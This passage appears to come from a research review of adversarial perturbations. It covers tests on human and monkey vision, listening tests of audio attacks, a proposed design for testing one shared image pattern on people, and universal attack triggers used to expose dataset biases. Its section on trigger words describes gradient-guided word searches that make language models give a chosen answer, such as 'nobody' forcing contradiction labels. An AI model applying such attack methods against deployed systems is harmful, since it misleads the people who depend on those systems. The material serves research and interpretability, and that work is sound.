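This assumes that $y$ is still the correct label for $x'$. The budget is supposed to guarantee that, but it only limits the size of the change. An attacker who alters the pixels around a dog's muzzle may be able to change the correct label within a budget that would be too small if the change were spread out as noise.

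An alternative rule is to compare the classifier's answer with what people say about the perturbed picture. The two rules can give opposite results, as they do here for a photograph that originally showed a dog.

| What people now see | Classifier's answer | Scored against the original label | Scored against people's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Bird | Error | Error |
| Bird | Bird | Error | Correct |
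| Bird | Dog | Correct | Error |

The first row is the classic adversarial example. The usual rule also counts the second row against the classifier, even though the classifier agrees with people. The third row is the opposite problem, because the rule credits the classifier for failing to respond to a change that people can see.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark. This raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy of people from 90.46% to 96.46%. They also found that the attacks used in adversarial training can produce invalid pictures. In one example, adversarial training would have trained the network to answer "horse" for a picture that people might see as a dog, or as something between a dog and a horse.

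People's answers can be the standard for testing a classifier, but not for testing people. If the majority's answer determines what a picture shows, the majority can never be fooled. Researchers therefore need another standard, such as what was originally photographed. If the original photo showed a dog, people who answer "bird" after it is perturbed are wrong. Robust perturbations do fool people by that standard.

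Another standard is what people say when they have more time to look, so a brief display fools them if they correct themselves after a longer look. The evidence for this kind of fooling is weaker with robust perturbations. Showing the pictures for 800 milliseconds instead of 100 made little difference in Gaziv and colleagues' (2023) experiment, and the people who labelled CIFAR-10 pictures could work at their own pace. Many of these pictures therefore seem to have acquired signs of a new category, which people report accurately. A stricter test would give people unlimited time, let them answer in their own words, and ask them both what the picture shows and what they think the original photograph showed.

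### Neurons in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys make it less likely that people are only guessing what the experimenter wants. They come from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in one monkey, where each site picks up the activity of a few nearby neurons. They defined a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response $r$ that a perturbation within the budget could cause, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its responses to plain photographs:

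$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|\right].$$

The researchers couldn't compute this maximum directly, so they used a robust ResNet-50 to predict the responses and made perturbations from its gradients. They showed these to the monkey, retrained the network on the recordings and repeated the process over six days. With an ℓ2 budget of 1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

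The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in robust ones. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the researchers used an imperfect model to attack them. With an average ℓ2 budget of about 4, perturbations made a site respond to pictures from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to pictures from its most preferred one. With a budget of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the most preferred category.

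A strong effect on one site doesn't mean the monkey sees a different object. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the category the site responded to most strongly. In a separate test, 50 people tried to detect perturbations with a budget of 1 and were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guo and colleagues suggest that other neurons or later stages may correct for such disturbances, or that object recognition is less robust than it seems. The experiment with nine categories supports the second possibility, at least for larger budgets.

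In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control neurons more precisely, using image-specific perturbations designed with a robust network. In six experiments with three monkeys, the perturbations were meant to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. One targeted site's natural responses ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the perturbed pictures raised its average to 514. In four experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended change. The effects were smaller and less precise than the network predicted.

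Unlike these two studies, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared perturbations from robust and ordinary networks, using a ResNet-50 of each kind. The two networks predicted neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make series of pictures meant to raise or lower a recording site's activity in equal steps, and correlated the intended steps with the recorded activity.

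| Monkey | Pictures made with the robust network | Pictures made with the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 | 0.470 |
| Second | 0.711 | 0.308 |

These averages cover only five sites per monkey, in areas that respond to faces, but the difference is large in both animals. The robust network's pictures emphasised the outline of the face, while the ordinary network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur.

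*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* describes a wider comparison by Prince and colleagues, which confirmed that a model can predict neurons' responses well without being able to control them. The models that failed to control neurons tended to produce very fine-grained changes, which affect neurons less. This may also explain why perturbations from ordinary classifiers have so little effect on what people see. Some of these models could still predict which pictures made by other models would control neurons. They had apparently learned features that neurons respond to, but their own gradients emphasised other changes.

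### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

So far, the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are fairly good models of human vision. The pictures that Reznik and colleagues designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, known as controversial stimuli, are a harder test. To make them, the researchers used a generator network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. An evolutionary search adjusted the numbers to minimise

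$$-\log P_1(A \mid x) - \log P_2(B \mid x),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to the labels $A$ and $B$. The total is small only if the first classifier is confident of $A$ and the second is confident of $B$. Each picture might thus be a "lion" to one network and a "race car" to the other.

The labels came from eight classes, and ten people judged each picture. A classifier's answers on the pictures made with it matched a participant's choice only 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it 85.0–86.8% of the time.

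The two classifiers in each pair must average 50%, but one could still score well above the other. If one classifier had divided pictures into classes as people do, it would have won most of its contests. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, and that classifier scored 85.5–87.9%. With real participants, none of the six pairs had a clear winner.

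The classifiers often disagreed with people even when the pictures weren't ambiguous. They matched people's answers only 45.3–54.5% of the time where all ten people agreed, and 48.0–52.6% of the time where people marked their answers as certain.

A model looks worse on pictures that target its own errors than it would on other pictures. On pictures made with the other three classifiers, each classifier matched people 64.6–72.0% of the time. People had an advantage because nobody can search for an individual person's errors in the same way. Such a search might also find odd blind spots that other people don't share. But the 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures fell short too, and the more robust ones weren't significantly closer to people.

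### Steering perception without sharing its boundaries

Perturbations made from a model can steer what people see even if the model doesn't label the same pictures "bird" as people do. Imagine that pictures vary only in how bird-like their shapes are ($s$) and how feathery their texture is ($t$). A person answers "bird" if $s > 2$ and "dog" otherwise. A robust classifier outputs "bird" if $s + t > 2$. An attacker who wants the output "bird" follows the classifier's gradient, which raises $s$ and $t$ equally.

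| Picture | Shape $s$ | Texture $t$ | Person | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Small perturbation | 1.1 | 1.1 | Dog | Bird |
| Perturbation twice as large | 2.2 | 2.2 | Bird | Bird |
| Feathery texture, dog-like shape | 0 | 5 | Dog | Bird |
| Bird-like shape, wrong texture | 5 | −5 | Bird | Dog |

The attack works on the person because it also raises $s$, although the person needs a perturbation twice as large. In the last two rows, however, the person and the classifier give opposite answers, and both are far from their own boundary. A search for controversial stimuli looks for such pictures. An ordinary classifier might rely mainly on a third property, such as a fine speckle that people hardly notice. An attack that followed its gradient would mostly add speckle, which would never push $s$ above 2.

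More generally, let $u$ be the direction in which a person's evidence for "bird" grows fastest, and $v$ the same direction for the classifier. A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ along $v$ raises the person's evidence in proportion to

$$\varepsilon \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $v$. Steering works whenever $\cos\theta$ is clearly positive and the budget is large enough. For the boundaries to match, the person and the classifier would have to switch answers at the same point for every picture, which is a much stronger condition.

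Adversarial training doesn't enforce that condition. Reznik and colleagues point out that it keeps a classifier's labels stable only within a small distance of natural photographs. The pictures they generated could lie well outside that region, where the training objective doesn't directly control the classifier's labels.

The two experiments also used different robust classifiers. Reznik and colleagues used classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ budget, while Gaziv and colleagues (2023) mainly used networks trained with an ℓ2 budget. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made from ℓ∞-trained networks affected people much less, so ℓ2-trained networks might also do better on controversial stimuli. Testing the same classifiers in both experiments would show how much of the apparent conflict comes from this difference.

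### One perturbation for every picture

All these experiments on people and monkeys used image-specific perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues (2025) did use their model of IT neurons to ask whether a fixed perturbation could work as well. They optimised perturbations for a batch of photographs and added a penalty for differences between them,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_k\left[\|\delta^{(k)} - \bar\delta\|_2\right]}{\|\bar\delta\|_2},$$

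where $\delta^{(k)}$ is the perturbation for photograph $k$ and $\bar\delta$ is the average perturbation. The penalty is zero when every photograph gets the same pattern. As the researchers increased its weight, the predicted effect on the chosen neurons fell, eventually to nothing. They suggest that this happens because the neurons' responses depend on the pixels in a highly non-linear way, so the same change has different effects on different photographs.

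This model prediction is a reason to expect less from a universal perturbation than from an image-specific one, but the researchers didn't test fixed perturbations on the monkeys. Their goal was also unusually strict, since the pattern had to move chosen neurons in one direction with few side effects. A universal perturbation for "bird" can use any combination of changes that makes "bird" the answer, and Park and colleagues found such patterns for a robust classifier with an ℓ2 budget of 30 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

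## Designing a test of one shared perturbation on people

A search of preprints and the wider web found no published experiment on whether one image pattern, shared across many photographs, biases people towards its target class, though one may exist. Xu and colleagues came closest when they asked ten volunteers to name photographs that carried targeted universal patterns, but naming can't reveal a small perceptual bias. Researchers have run more listening tests with universal perturbations of sound, and these offer some lessons for an experiment with pictures.

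### Shared noise in speech recordings

A universal perturbation for sound is one fixed noise that makes a speech recogniser err on many recordings. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, attacked a network that sorts one-second recordings into commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop". They adapted the 2017 method for images to make untargeted noises, each designed to work on recordings of one command spoken by many people. On new recordings, the noises changed the network's answer 81% of the time for "go" and 41% for "left", averaged over five noises per command.

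Eighteen people each listened to 12 clips, about half of them perturbed, and said which command they heard. They made 13 mistakes in 216 answers, nine on plain clips and four on perturbed ones, so the noise didn't measurably harm their understanding. The attack wasn't designed to produce a particular wrong word, so the experiment couldn't test whether people heard one.

The same people often noticed the noise. In a second task, they heard a plain clip and a perturbed one, then heard one of the two again and had to say which it was, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

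| Loudness of the original recording | Correct answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| Loud | 55.6% | 38–72% |

Under a common standard, such noise is acceptable if its peak is at least 32 decibels below the recording's peak, or at most about 2.5% as high. In every class except silence, roughly 90% or more of the perturbed recordings met this standard, yet people easily heard the noise in quiet and medium-volume clips. *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (University of the Basque Country, 2021) describes the published version of the study, which had 36 participants and also found the usual measures unreliable. A limit on the size of an image perturbation could mislead in the same way, since a pattern that disappears in foliage may show up in a clear sky.

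The finding for loud clips is also a weak null result. Vadillo and Santana conclude that people couldn't tell these clips apart, but each row of the table represents only 36 answers, and the interval for loud clips includes both 50% and 70%.

Other tests of universal sound perturbations give less evidence about what people hear. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019), targeted noises made with the better of two methods caused five networks to give the target label to 85–97% of new environmental recordings, while listeners heard the noise but still recognised the original sound. In *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), 49 people rated the sound quality of speech with universal perturbations, some of them aimed at the phrase "open the door". Three earlier methods scored 1.2–1.6 out of 5, and the new one scored 2.9. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) had listeners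 rate the naturalness of reusable sounds that an attacker plays just before someone speaks. These scored 2.4–2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real background sounds. Neither survey asked people what words they heard.

### Hearing a noise and hearing the target word

Some studies of perturbations made for single recordings did ask listeners about words. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) hid phrases such as "hello world" in six clips of music and played each clip to 25 people. Between 32% and 56% of them heard something abnormal, depending on the clip, but nobody heard the hidden phrase. When people then had to pick the phrase from a list of eight or say they weren't sure, most said they weren't sure, and at most 8% picked the right one. Across all six clips, about 46 people picked a phrase and six were right, which is 13%, almost exactly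 the 12.5% expected from guessing.

With other methods, too, people noticed noise much more often than they heard the target. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), evaluators reported noise in 83% of clips with perturbations designed to be hidden beneath louder sounds, and in 6% of plain clips. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), about 15% of participants reported background speech, but people recognised only 3.7% of the hidden commands after a second listen. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people recognised the original word in 92.0% of perturbed clips and 93.5% of plain ones, and never gave the attack's target label.

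People who can't write down a message may still have picked up part of it. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, used speech commands that a program had stripped of everything the recogniser didn't need. In an earlier study, nobody could transcribe such commands. But when Lepori and Firestone played a clip forwards and backwards, people picked the one that contained English 70.6% of the time. They also chose the missing last word of a well-known phrase 67.6% of the time and the answer to a spoken sum 64.6% of the time, with two options in each task. These clips contained the remains of real speech, so the result doesn't show that people hear targets in adversarial noise. A test of one shared image pattern still needs a task this sensitive, because a null result from a less sensitive one would mean little.

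### The choice on each trial

The two-target task that Veerabadran and colleagues used with image-specific perturbations is sensitive enough to suit universal ones. Participants would see two copies of a photograph, one with a universal "bird" pattern and the other with a universal "truck" pattern of equal norm. They would choose the more bird-like copy on some trials and the more truck-like copy on others, which cancels out any fixed preference for one pattern. A few trials should have obvious answers, to catch people who aren't paying attention. The instructions shouldn't mention machines, because that could encourage people to guess how a machine would label the images.

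The patterns should come from several ordinary networks and several robust ones, and should cover at least four targets. Both kinds of network should supply patterns at ℓ2 budgets of 6 and 30 (for 224 × 224 pictures with pixels from 0 to 1). Robust networks usually need the larger budget, but comparing ordinary patterns at 6 with robust ones at 30 would confuse the effect of the network with the effect of the budget. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check that the patterns still work on networks at the size shown on screen. They should also measure the norm again after adding each pattern, because very dark or bright pixels can't always change by the full amount.

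The same task can measure the bias from other kinds of perturbation, as long as each "bird" version is compared with a "truck" version of the same kind.

| Kind of perturbation | What it has in common with the universal pattern | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Image-specific perturbation | Norm, target and source network | Whether fitting the perturbation to the photograph adds to the bias |
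| Universal pattern, upside down | Norm, texture and shapes | Whether the shapes have to be upright |
| Universal pattern, cut into tiles and shuffled | Norm and fine texture | Whether whole shapes matter |
| Faint photograph of the target | Norm and target | Whether people can use a real bird this faint |

Pairing an intact pattern directly with a shuffled one would be simpler, but people might choose the intact one just because it has more visible structure.

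Elsayed and colleagues flipped their perturbations to destroy the match between perturbation and photograph. A universal pattern isn't matched to any one photograph, and an upside-down bird's head may still look like a bird, so a bias from flipped patterns wouldn't mean the experiment had failed. Cutting the pattern into tiles and shuffling them is a stronger control. Tiles of 28 × 28 pixels would give 64 pieces, and shuffling them would break up anything much larger than a tile without changing the norm. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where tiles meet, so the researchers should soften the joins and try several tile sizes. If the bias persisted with tiles of 56 pixels but not 14, people would probably be using shapes of intermediate size.

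To make the faint photograph, the researchers take a picture $b$ of a bird, subtract its average colour $\bar b$ and scale the result to the budget:

$$\delta_{\text{photo}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{b-\bar b}{\|b-\bar b\|_2}.$$

If people don't favour this copy when asked about birds, the task may be too hard at that budget. The result would be much more informative if faint photographs biased people's choices but universal patterns did not.

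Perturbations with equal norms can differ in how noticeable they are, as the quiet recordings showed. A separate group should therefore choose which copy looks more altered, so the researchers can check whether the bias follows visible distortion.

### Seeing the same pattern many times

Participants can learn a universal pattern because it stays the same while the photographs change. Suppose the pattern shifts pixel values by about 4 of 255 levels, and a photograph's own values vary by about 60. The pattern is then about 15 times weaker than the photograph. Averaging 50 unrelated photographs that carry the pattern reduces the photographs' variation by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7, but leaves the pattern unchanged, so the pattern becomes about half as strong as what remains of the photographs. People don't average photographs that precisely, but they may eventually notice a faint curve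 that always appears in the same corner. Image-specific perturbations hardly raise this problem, because each photograph has a different one.

Someone who notices the curve might decide it looks like a beak and choose that copy whenever the question is about birds, which would produce a bias that wasn't there at first. Another person might arbitrarily decide that the other pattern means "bird". If half the participants made each decision, the average would stay at 50% even though everyone had learned to tell the patterns apart, but the results would vary much more from person to person. Repetition could also make people less sensitive to the pattern and hide a bias that was present on the first trial.

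The cleanest solution is one trial per person, but that takes thousands of people. An option that needs fewer people is to make 50 pairs of patterns and show each person every pair once, always on a new photograph. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because Park and colleagues found that patterns for the same class often contain similar shapes. So the researchers should also report the results for each person's first trial and estimate how the bias changes over the session.

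A second group could see the same pair of patterns on 50 photographs, which would measure learning directly. A third group could see 50 photographs with a single pair of image-specific perturbations, each computed for some other photograph. These perturbations would repeat just as often but lose most of their effect on networks. If bias rose similarly in both groups, that would suggest the cause was repetition rather than anything specific to universal patterns.

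At the end of the session, participants should try to pick out the patterns they saw from similar new ones, first at normal strength and then amplified, and say what the patterns look like. This check has to come last so it doesn't reveal what to look for. It can show whether people who remember the patterns also show more bias, but it shouldn't be used to exclude anyone's data. A person can miss a pattern during the experiment and still recognise it when asked, and excluding everyone who recognises the patterns might remove the people who were most sensitive to them.

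### How many trials

Suppose the true rate of choices towards the target is $p_1$, and guessing gives $p_0 = 0.5$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the bias), the number of independent trials is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a rate of 52% takes about 4,900 trials, while detecting 55% takes about 780. The 52% comes from Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest image-specific perturbations, so applying it to a universal pattern is an inference, and the true rate could be lower.

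Trials from the same person aren't independent, because some people are more sensitive than others. If each person completes $m$ trials and any two of a person's answers have a correlation of $\rho$, the researchers need to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 50 trials per person and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is

$$1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98,$$

so detecting 52% takes about 9,700 trials, or 194 people. Detecting 55% takes about 1,550 trials, or 31 people.

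A correlation of 0.02 means that people's true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Veerabadran and colleagues' results at their smallest budget are consistent with correlations from 0 to about 0.04, assuming that each person made 24 choices at that budget. The correlation could be higher if people learned a shared pattern and chose consistently for or against it. At a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need about 580 people instead of 194.

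These numbers cover only one kind of perturbation from one kind of network at one budget. Testing every combination of the two kinds of network, the two budgets and the kinds of perturbation above, plus faint photographs at each budget, would take 18 separate groups and about 3,500 people. Comparing two groups takes even more data than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. Showing that image-specific perturbations produce a rate 2 points higher than universal ones would take about 9,800 independent trials in each group, before allowing for correlated answers.

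It would therefore make sense to start with patterns from robust networks at the larger budget, together with faint photographs. If these don't affect people's judgments, the smaller patterns are unlikely to.

### Why more people can't replace more patterns

An experiment with one "bird" pattern and 10,000 people would precisely measure that pattern's effect, but it wouldn't show whether universal patterns for "bird" generally bias people, because some may contain a clear beak and others just a few curves. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks depended heavily on which images the experimenters chose. Researchers therefore need to sample patterns, as well as people and photographs, and include all three in the statistical model.

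A mixed model does this by treating each group as a random sample from a larger population. If $y = 1$ when a person chooses the predicted copy, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \beta + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{pattern}} + w_{\text{photograph}}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall bias, and the other terms allow people, photographs and pattern pairs to differ from the average. These terms are called random effects because the researchers estimate how much each group varies, so the uncertainty in $\beta$ covers new people, photographs and patterns. A fuller model would also allow some patterns to work especially well on particular photographs.

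If the rates for different pairs of patterns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the chance of detecting an average of 52% depends strongly on the number of pairs. The figures below are for the same test as before and leave out variation between photographs.

| Pairs of patterns | Power with 194 people | Power with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 52% |
| 10 | 55% | 89% |
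| 40 | 73% | More than 99% |
| 100 | 77% | More than 99% |

With four pairs, even an unlimited number of people would give only about an even chance of detecting the bias, since by luck all four could be unusually good or bad. The actual chance would be somewhat lower, because the researchers would have to estimate the variation between pairs. The patterns also need to come from different networks and base sets. Fifty optimisation runs on one network might produce 50 similar birds, and the researchers would learn little from them about patterns from other networks.

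The choice of statistical model can change whether a result is significant. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 audio and multimedia researchers tried to tell attacked clips from plain ones, using 12 pairs. Their average accuracy wasn't significantly above chance in a conservative test, but it might have been with a mixed model. Researchers should therefore publish their statistical model, sample size and rules for excluding people before collecting data, as Lepori and Firestone did for their listening experiments.

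### Predictions to publish in advance

Several views of how perturbations affect people lead to different predictions for this experiment. All are inferences, mostly from image-specific perturbations or from tests on networks.

If people and ordinary networks respond to the same faint statistical cues, as Veerabadran and colleagues suggest, universal patterns from ordinary networks should bias people slightly, and more so as the budget grows. Shuffling shouldn't remove all of the bias, because many of those cues could be in the fine texture.

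If image-specific perturbations work mainly by sharpening or softening edges already in the photograph, universal patterns from the same networks should do much worse and might have no effect, because they can't follow those edges.

If people respond to the birds and trucks they can recognise in the amplified patterns, the bias should be strongest for the patterns other people name most easily, and shuffling should remove most of the bias. Park and colleagues found that the most recognisable patches had the most effect on an ordinary network, but didn't test whether those patches influence people.

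Gaziv and colleagues' results with image-specific perturbations suggest that patterns from robust networks should influence people more than patterns of the same norm from ordinary networks. The difference should be clearest at the larger budget. If any bias comes from learning the pattern during the experiment, the rate should start near 50% and rise with repetition.

More than one of these views could be right. For example, a pattern from a robust network might bias people through its shapes, and one from an ordinary network might bias them through its texture.

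### What each outcome would show

In this table, "bias" means a rate reliably above 50% in the two-target task.

| Outcome | Best explanation | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intact universal patterns cause bias, but shuffled ones don't | People use shapes larger than the tiles | The joins between tiles may distract people |
| Intact and shuffled patterns cause similar bias | People use texture or other local cues | The tiles may be large enough to contain a beak or a wheel |
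| Image-specific perturbations cause bias, but universal ones don't | The perturbation has to fit the photograph | Universal patterns may need a larger budget |
| Patterns from robust networks cause bias, but those from ordinary networks of equal norm don't | The cues that robust networks use are closer to the ones people use | Patterns from robust networks may be easier to see |
| Bias appears only after repeated exposure | People learn the pattern | First trials alone may be too few to detect a small bias |
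| Only a few patterns cause bias | Working on many photographs isn't enough to influence people | A few patterns may stand out by luck, so new people should see them again |
| Faint photographs cause bias, but universal patterns stay close to 50% | Any average bias from universal patterns is very small at this budget | Other targets or networks may give different results |
| Nothing causes bias, including faint photographs | The task or the budget can't reveal the effect | The result says almost nothing about universal patterns |

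The last two rows are both null results, but only the first is evidence against a bias. The strength of that evidence depends on the interval around the estimate. If 194 people each completed 50 trials, with 50 pairs of patterns that varied by 2 points, a measured rate of 50% would have a 95% interval of about 48.5% to 51.5%. That would rule out an average rate of 52% for patterns of this kind, but not 51%. The researchers should therefore decide in advance how small a bias would still interest them.

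If universal patterns did cause bias, a second experiment could test whether they fool people in the stronger sense. New participants would see one perturbed photograph at a time, with no time limit and no list of labels, and type what it showed. Their answers could be scored as in *Did you hear that?* (2018), which had 23 people label 1,500 perturbed speech clips and counted the answers that matched the original word, the target word or neither. The original word accounted for 89% of the answers. With photographs of vases and a "bird" pattern, only an increase in the answer "bird" would show that the pattern had its intended effect.

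## Using universal perturbations to look for hidden biases

Suppose a classifier has learned to label a photograph "sheep" when it contains a wire fence, because most of the sheep in its training photographs stood behind one. The fence is a hidden bias, an unintended cue that sways a model across many inputs. Ordinary test photographs may not expose it, because the sheep in them usually stand behind fences too.

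Universal perturbations are a plausible way to look for such cues because they have to work whatever the photograph shows. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) says they reveal a model's intrinsic characteristics to some extent, and *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) takes their existence as a sign of systemic vulnerabilities.

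A vulnerability isn't necessarily a bias, though. If nothing in ordinary photographs resembles the pattern, an attacker can still use it, but it doesn't distort the model's everyday answers. To show a bias, researchers have to find a natural cue with the same effect.

### Dominant labels

The wrong labels gave the first hint of a bias. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added an untargeted pattern to ImageNet photographs and drew an arrow from each class to the label that GoogLeNet then gave most of that class's pictures. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within a cluster most of them pointed to a single dominant label, which nobody had chosen in advance. One part of the graph on their conference poster contains household labels such as "pillow", "quilt", "wardrobe" and "window shade". *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) repeated the exercise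 on another collection and found that labels tended to change to a related category, such as from cat to dog.

Later methods made the dominant labels much more common. *Dominant Patterns* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2021) looked for a pattern that makes a network's output the same with or without a photograph underneath. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) instead made the network's internal features for the perturbed photograph as different as possible from those for the plain one. Both used an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 and networks from the same public library. The table gives the most common label and its share of all perturbed photographs.

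| Network | 2021 method | 2022 method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Sock, 84.1% | Brain coral, 93.3% |
| VGG-19 | Common iguana, 92.9% | Brain coral, 93.5% |
| ResNet-152 | Theatre curtain, 84.4% | Theatre curtain, 86.4% |

One of at least three ways to read these results is Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' guess that these labels occupy large regions of picture space. If each network had a single largest region, its dominant label should stay the same whatever method produced the perturbation. That holds for ResNet-152 but not for the VGG networks. VGG-16's label also changed from "sock" to "church" when the 2021 method used photographs from COCO instead of ImageNet.

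Alternatively, the networks may treat certain textures as strong evidence for certain classes. Ye and colleagues (2021) describe their patterns as regular textures, and brain coral and theatre curtains both fill a photograph with repeated folds. For three self-attention networks, the dominant labels in the 2022 paper were "spider web", "strainer" and "umbrella", which also suggest repeated lines. This explanation is the closest to a hidden bias, since real photographs contain folds and meshes. But it's easy to find a texture in almost any object after the fact, and "sock" and "church" fit less well.

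The labels may also reflect how the patterns were optimised. Zhang and colleagues call the dominant label a "pseudo-target class" that results from the optimisation. Changing only the similarity measure in the 2021 method reduced the share of VGG-19's answers that matched the pattern's own label from 92.9% to 30.4% or 9.2%, depending on the measure. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator with a reward for producing varied patterns. With its patterns, 257 labels accounted for 95% of the VGG-F network's answers, compared with 173 for the 2017 method. If the answers were spread evenly over all 1,000 labels, it would take 950. On ResNet-50, raising the weight of the reward from 0.1 to 10 increased the number of labels from 253 to 348 but lowered the fooling rate from 89.0% to 76.3%.

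A targeted attack gives a better idea of how special a dominant label is than an untargeted one does. Ye and colleagues (2022) made targeted patterns for VGG-16 and reached a success rate of 93.7% for "brain coral", compared with 72.7–83.7% for ten randomly chosen classes. Brain coral is therefore only a moderately easier target, but an untargeted optimiser that always takes the easiest route can turn a moderate advantage into near-total dominance. A dominant label is a reasonable place to start looking for a bias, but it is weak evidence of one.

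### Trigger words and a flawed dataset

The clearest confirmed case comes from language. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for words that, when added to any input, make a model give a chosen answer. One of their targets was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must classify the second sentence as following from the first (entailment), contradicting it, or doing neither (neutral).

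Words have no small changes comparable to shifting a pixel value, so the search works by substitution. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, $e$. Starting with "the" in front of every second sentence, the program averages the gradient of the loss over a batch of pairs and picks the replacement that should lower the loss most:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{e' \in V} \; (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_e \mathcal{L},$$

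where $V$ contains the representations of all the words the model knows. The program then tests the best candidates and repeats the process.

Adding the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. On a model not used in the search, it cut accuracy on those pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%. "Nobody" can change what a sentence means, so it isn't an ideal example. But "championship" pushed 98.4% of the entailment pairs to "neutral", which is much harder to defend as a reading of the sentence.

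Wallace and colleagues then checked whether the triggers matched a known flaw in SNLI, where some words appear mostly in sentences with one label. They measured the association between a word and a label by their pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is above zero when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction of any word in the dataset. "Sleeping" and "cats", two other triggers for contradiction, ranked in the top 0.01%.

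They also ran the test in reverse, adding words strongly associated with contradiction to entailment pairs without any search. Accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This is stronger evidence than the match between lists, because the prediction came from the dataset alone, without the optimiser. They could have gone further by retraining the models on data without these associations.

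Word associations don't explain every trigger, because some were only weakly associated with their target label. For example, "adoptive", a trigger for the neutral label, ranked above only 27% of words by association with that label. Word associations also failed to explain the triggers for models that answer questions about a paragraph. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from the words most typical of text near the right answers, these triggers worked only slightly better than inserting the target answer alone.

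For those models, the researchers had more success with the hypothesis that the models mainly look for an answer of the right type, such as a name for a "who" question. They cut every question down to its question word and tried the triggers again. The attacked model gave the target answer every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why", compared with about 30–50% for full questions.

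A retest shows why such findings need controls. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) compared computed triggers on SNLI with random and hand-picked words. On one set of examples, the computed trigger "mars" reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0.1%, but the random word "sisters" reduced it to 0.6% and the hand-picked word "spaghetti" to 19.6%. Testing only "mars" might have suggested that the model had a peculiar association with planets. Some of the random words may have worked because they are artefacts too, since Wallace and colleagues' own triggers include "siblings" and "zombies". Even so, the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which property of a word caused it.

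### Pasting real objects into photographs

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, applied a similar check to images. Their attacks were visible patches covering one sixteenth of the picture, rather than faint patterns over all of it. They made each patch by altering the internal state of an image generator, so the patches tend to show coherent shapes rather than speckle. They chose the alteration that best pushed a ResNet-50 towards the target label, averaged over many photographs, patch positions and distortions such as blur and rotation.

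When they made patches to get the network to classify bees as flies, they noticed coloured circles in the patches. This suggested that the network mistakes a bee for a fly when colourful balls are nearby. To test this, they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the picture showed a bee, and was now 97% confident that it showed a fly. Patches for getting Indian elephants classified as African ones led them to paste in a blue object, which also worked.

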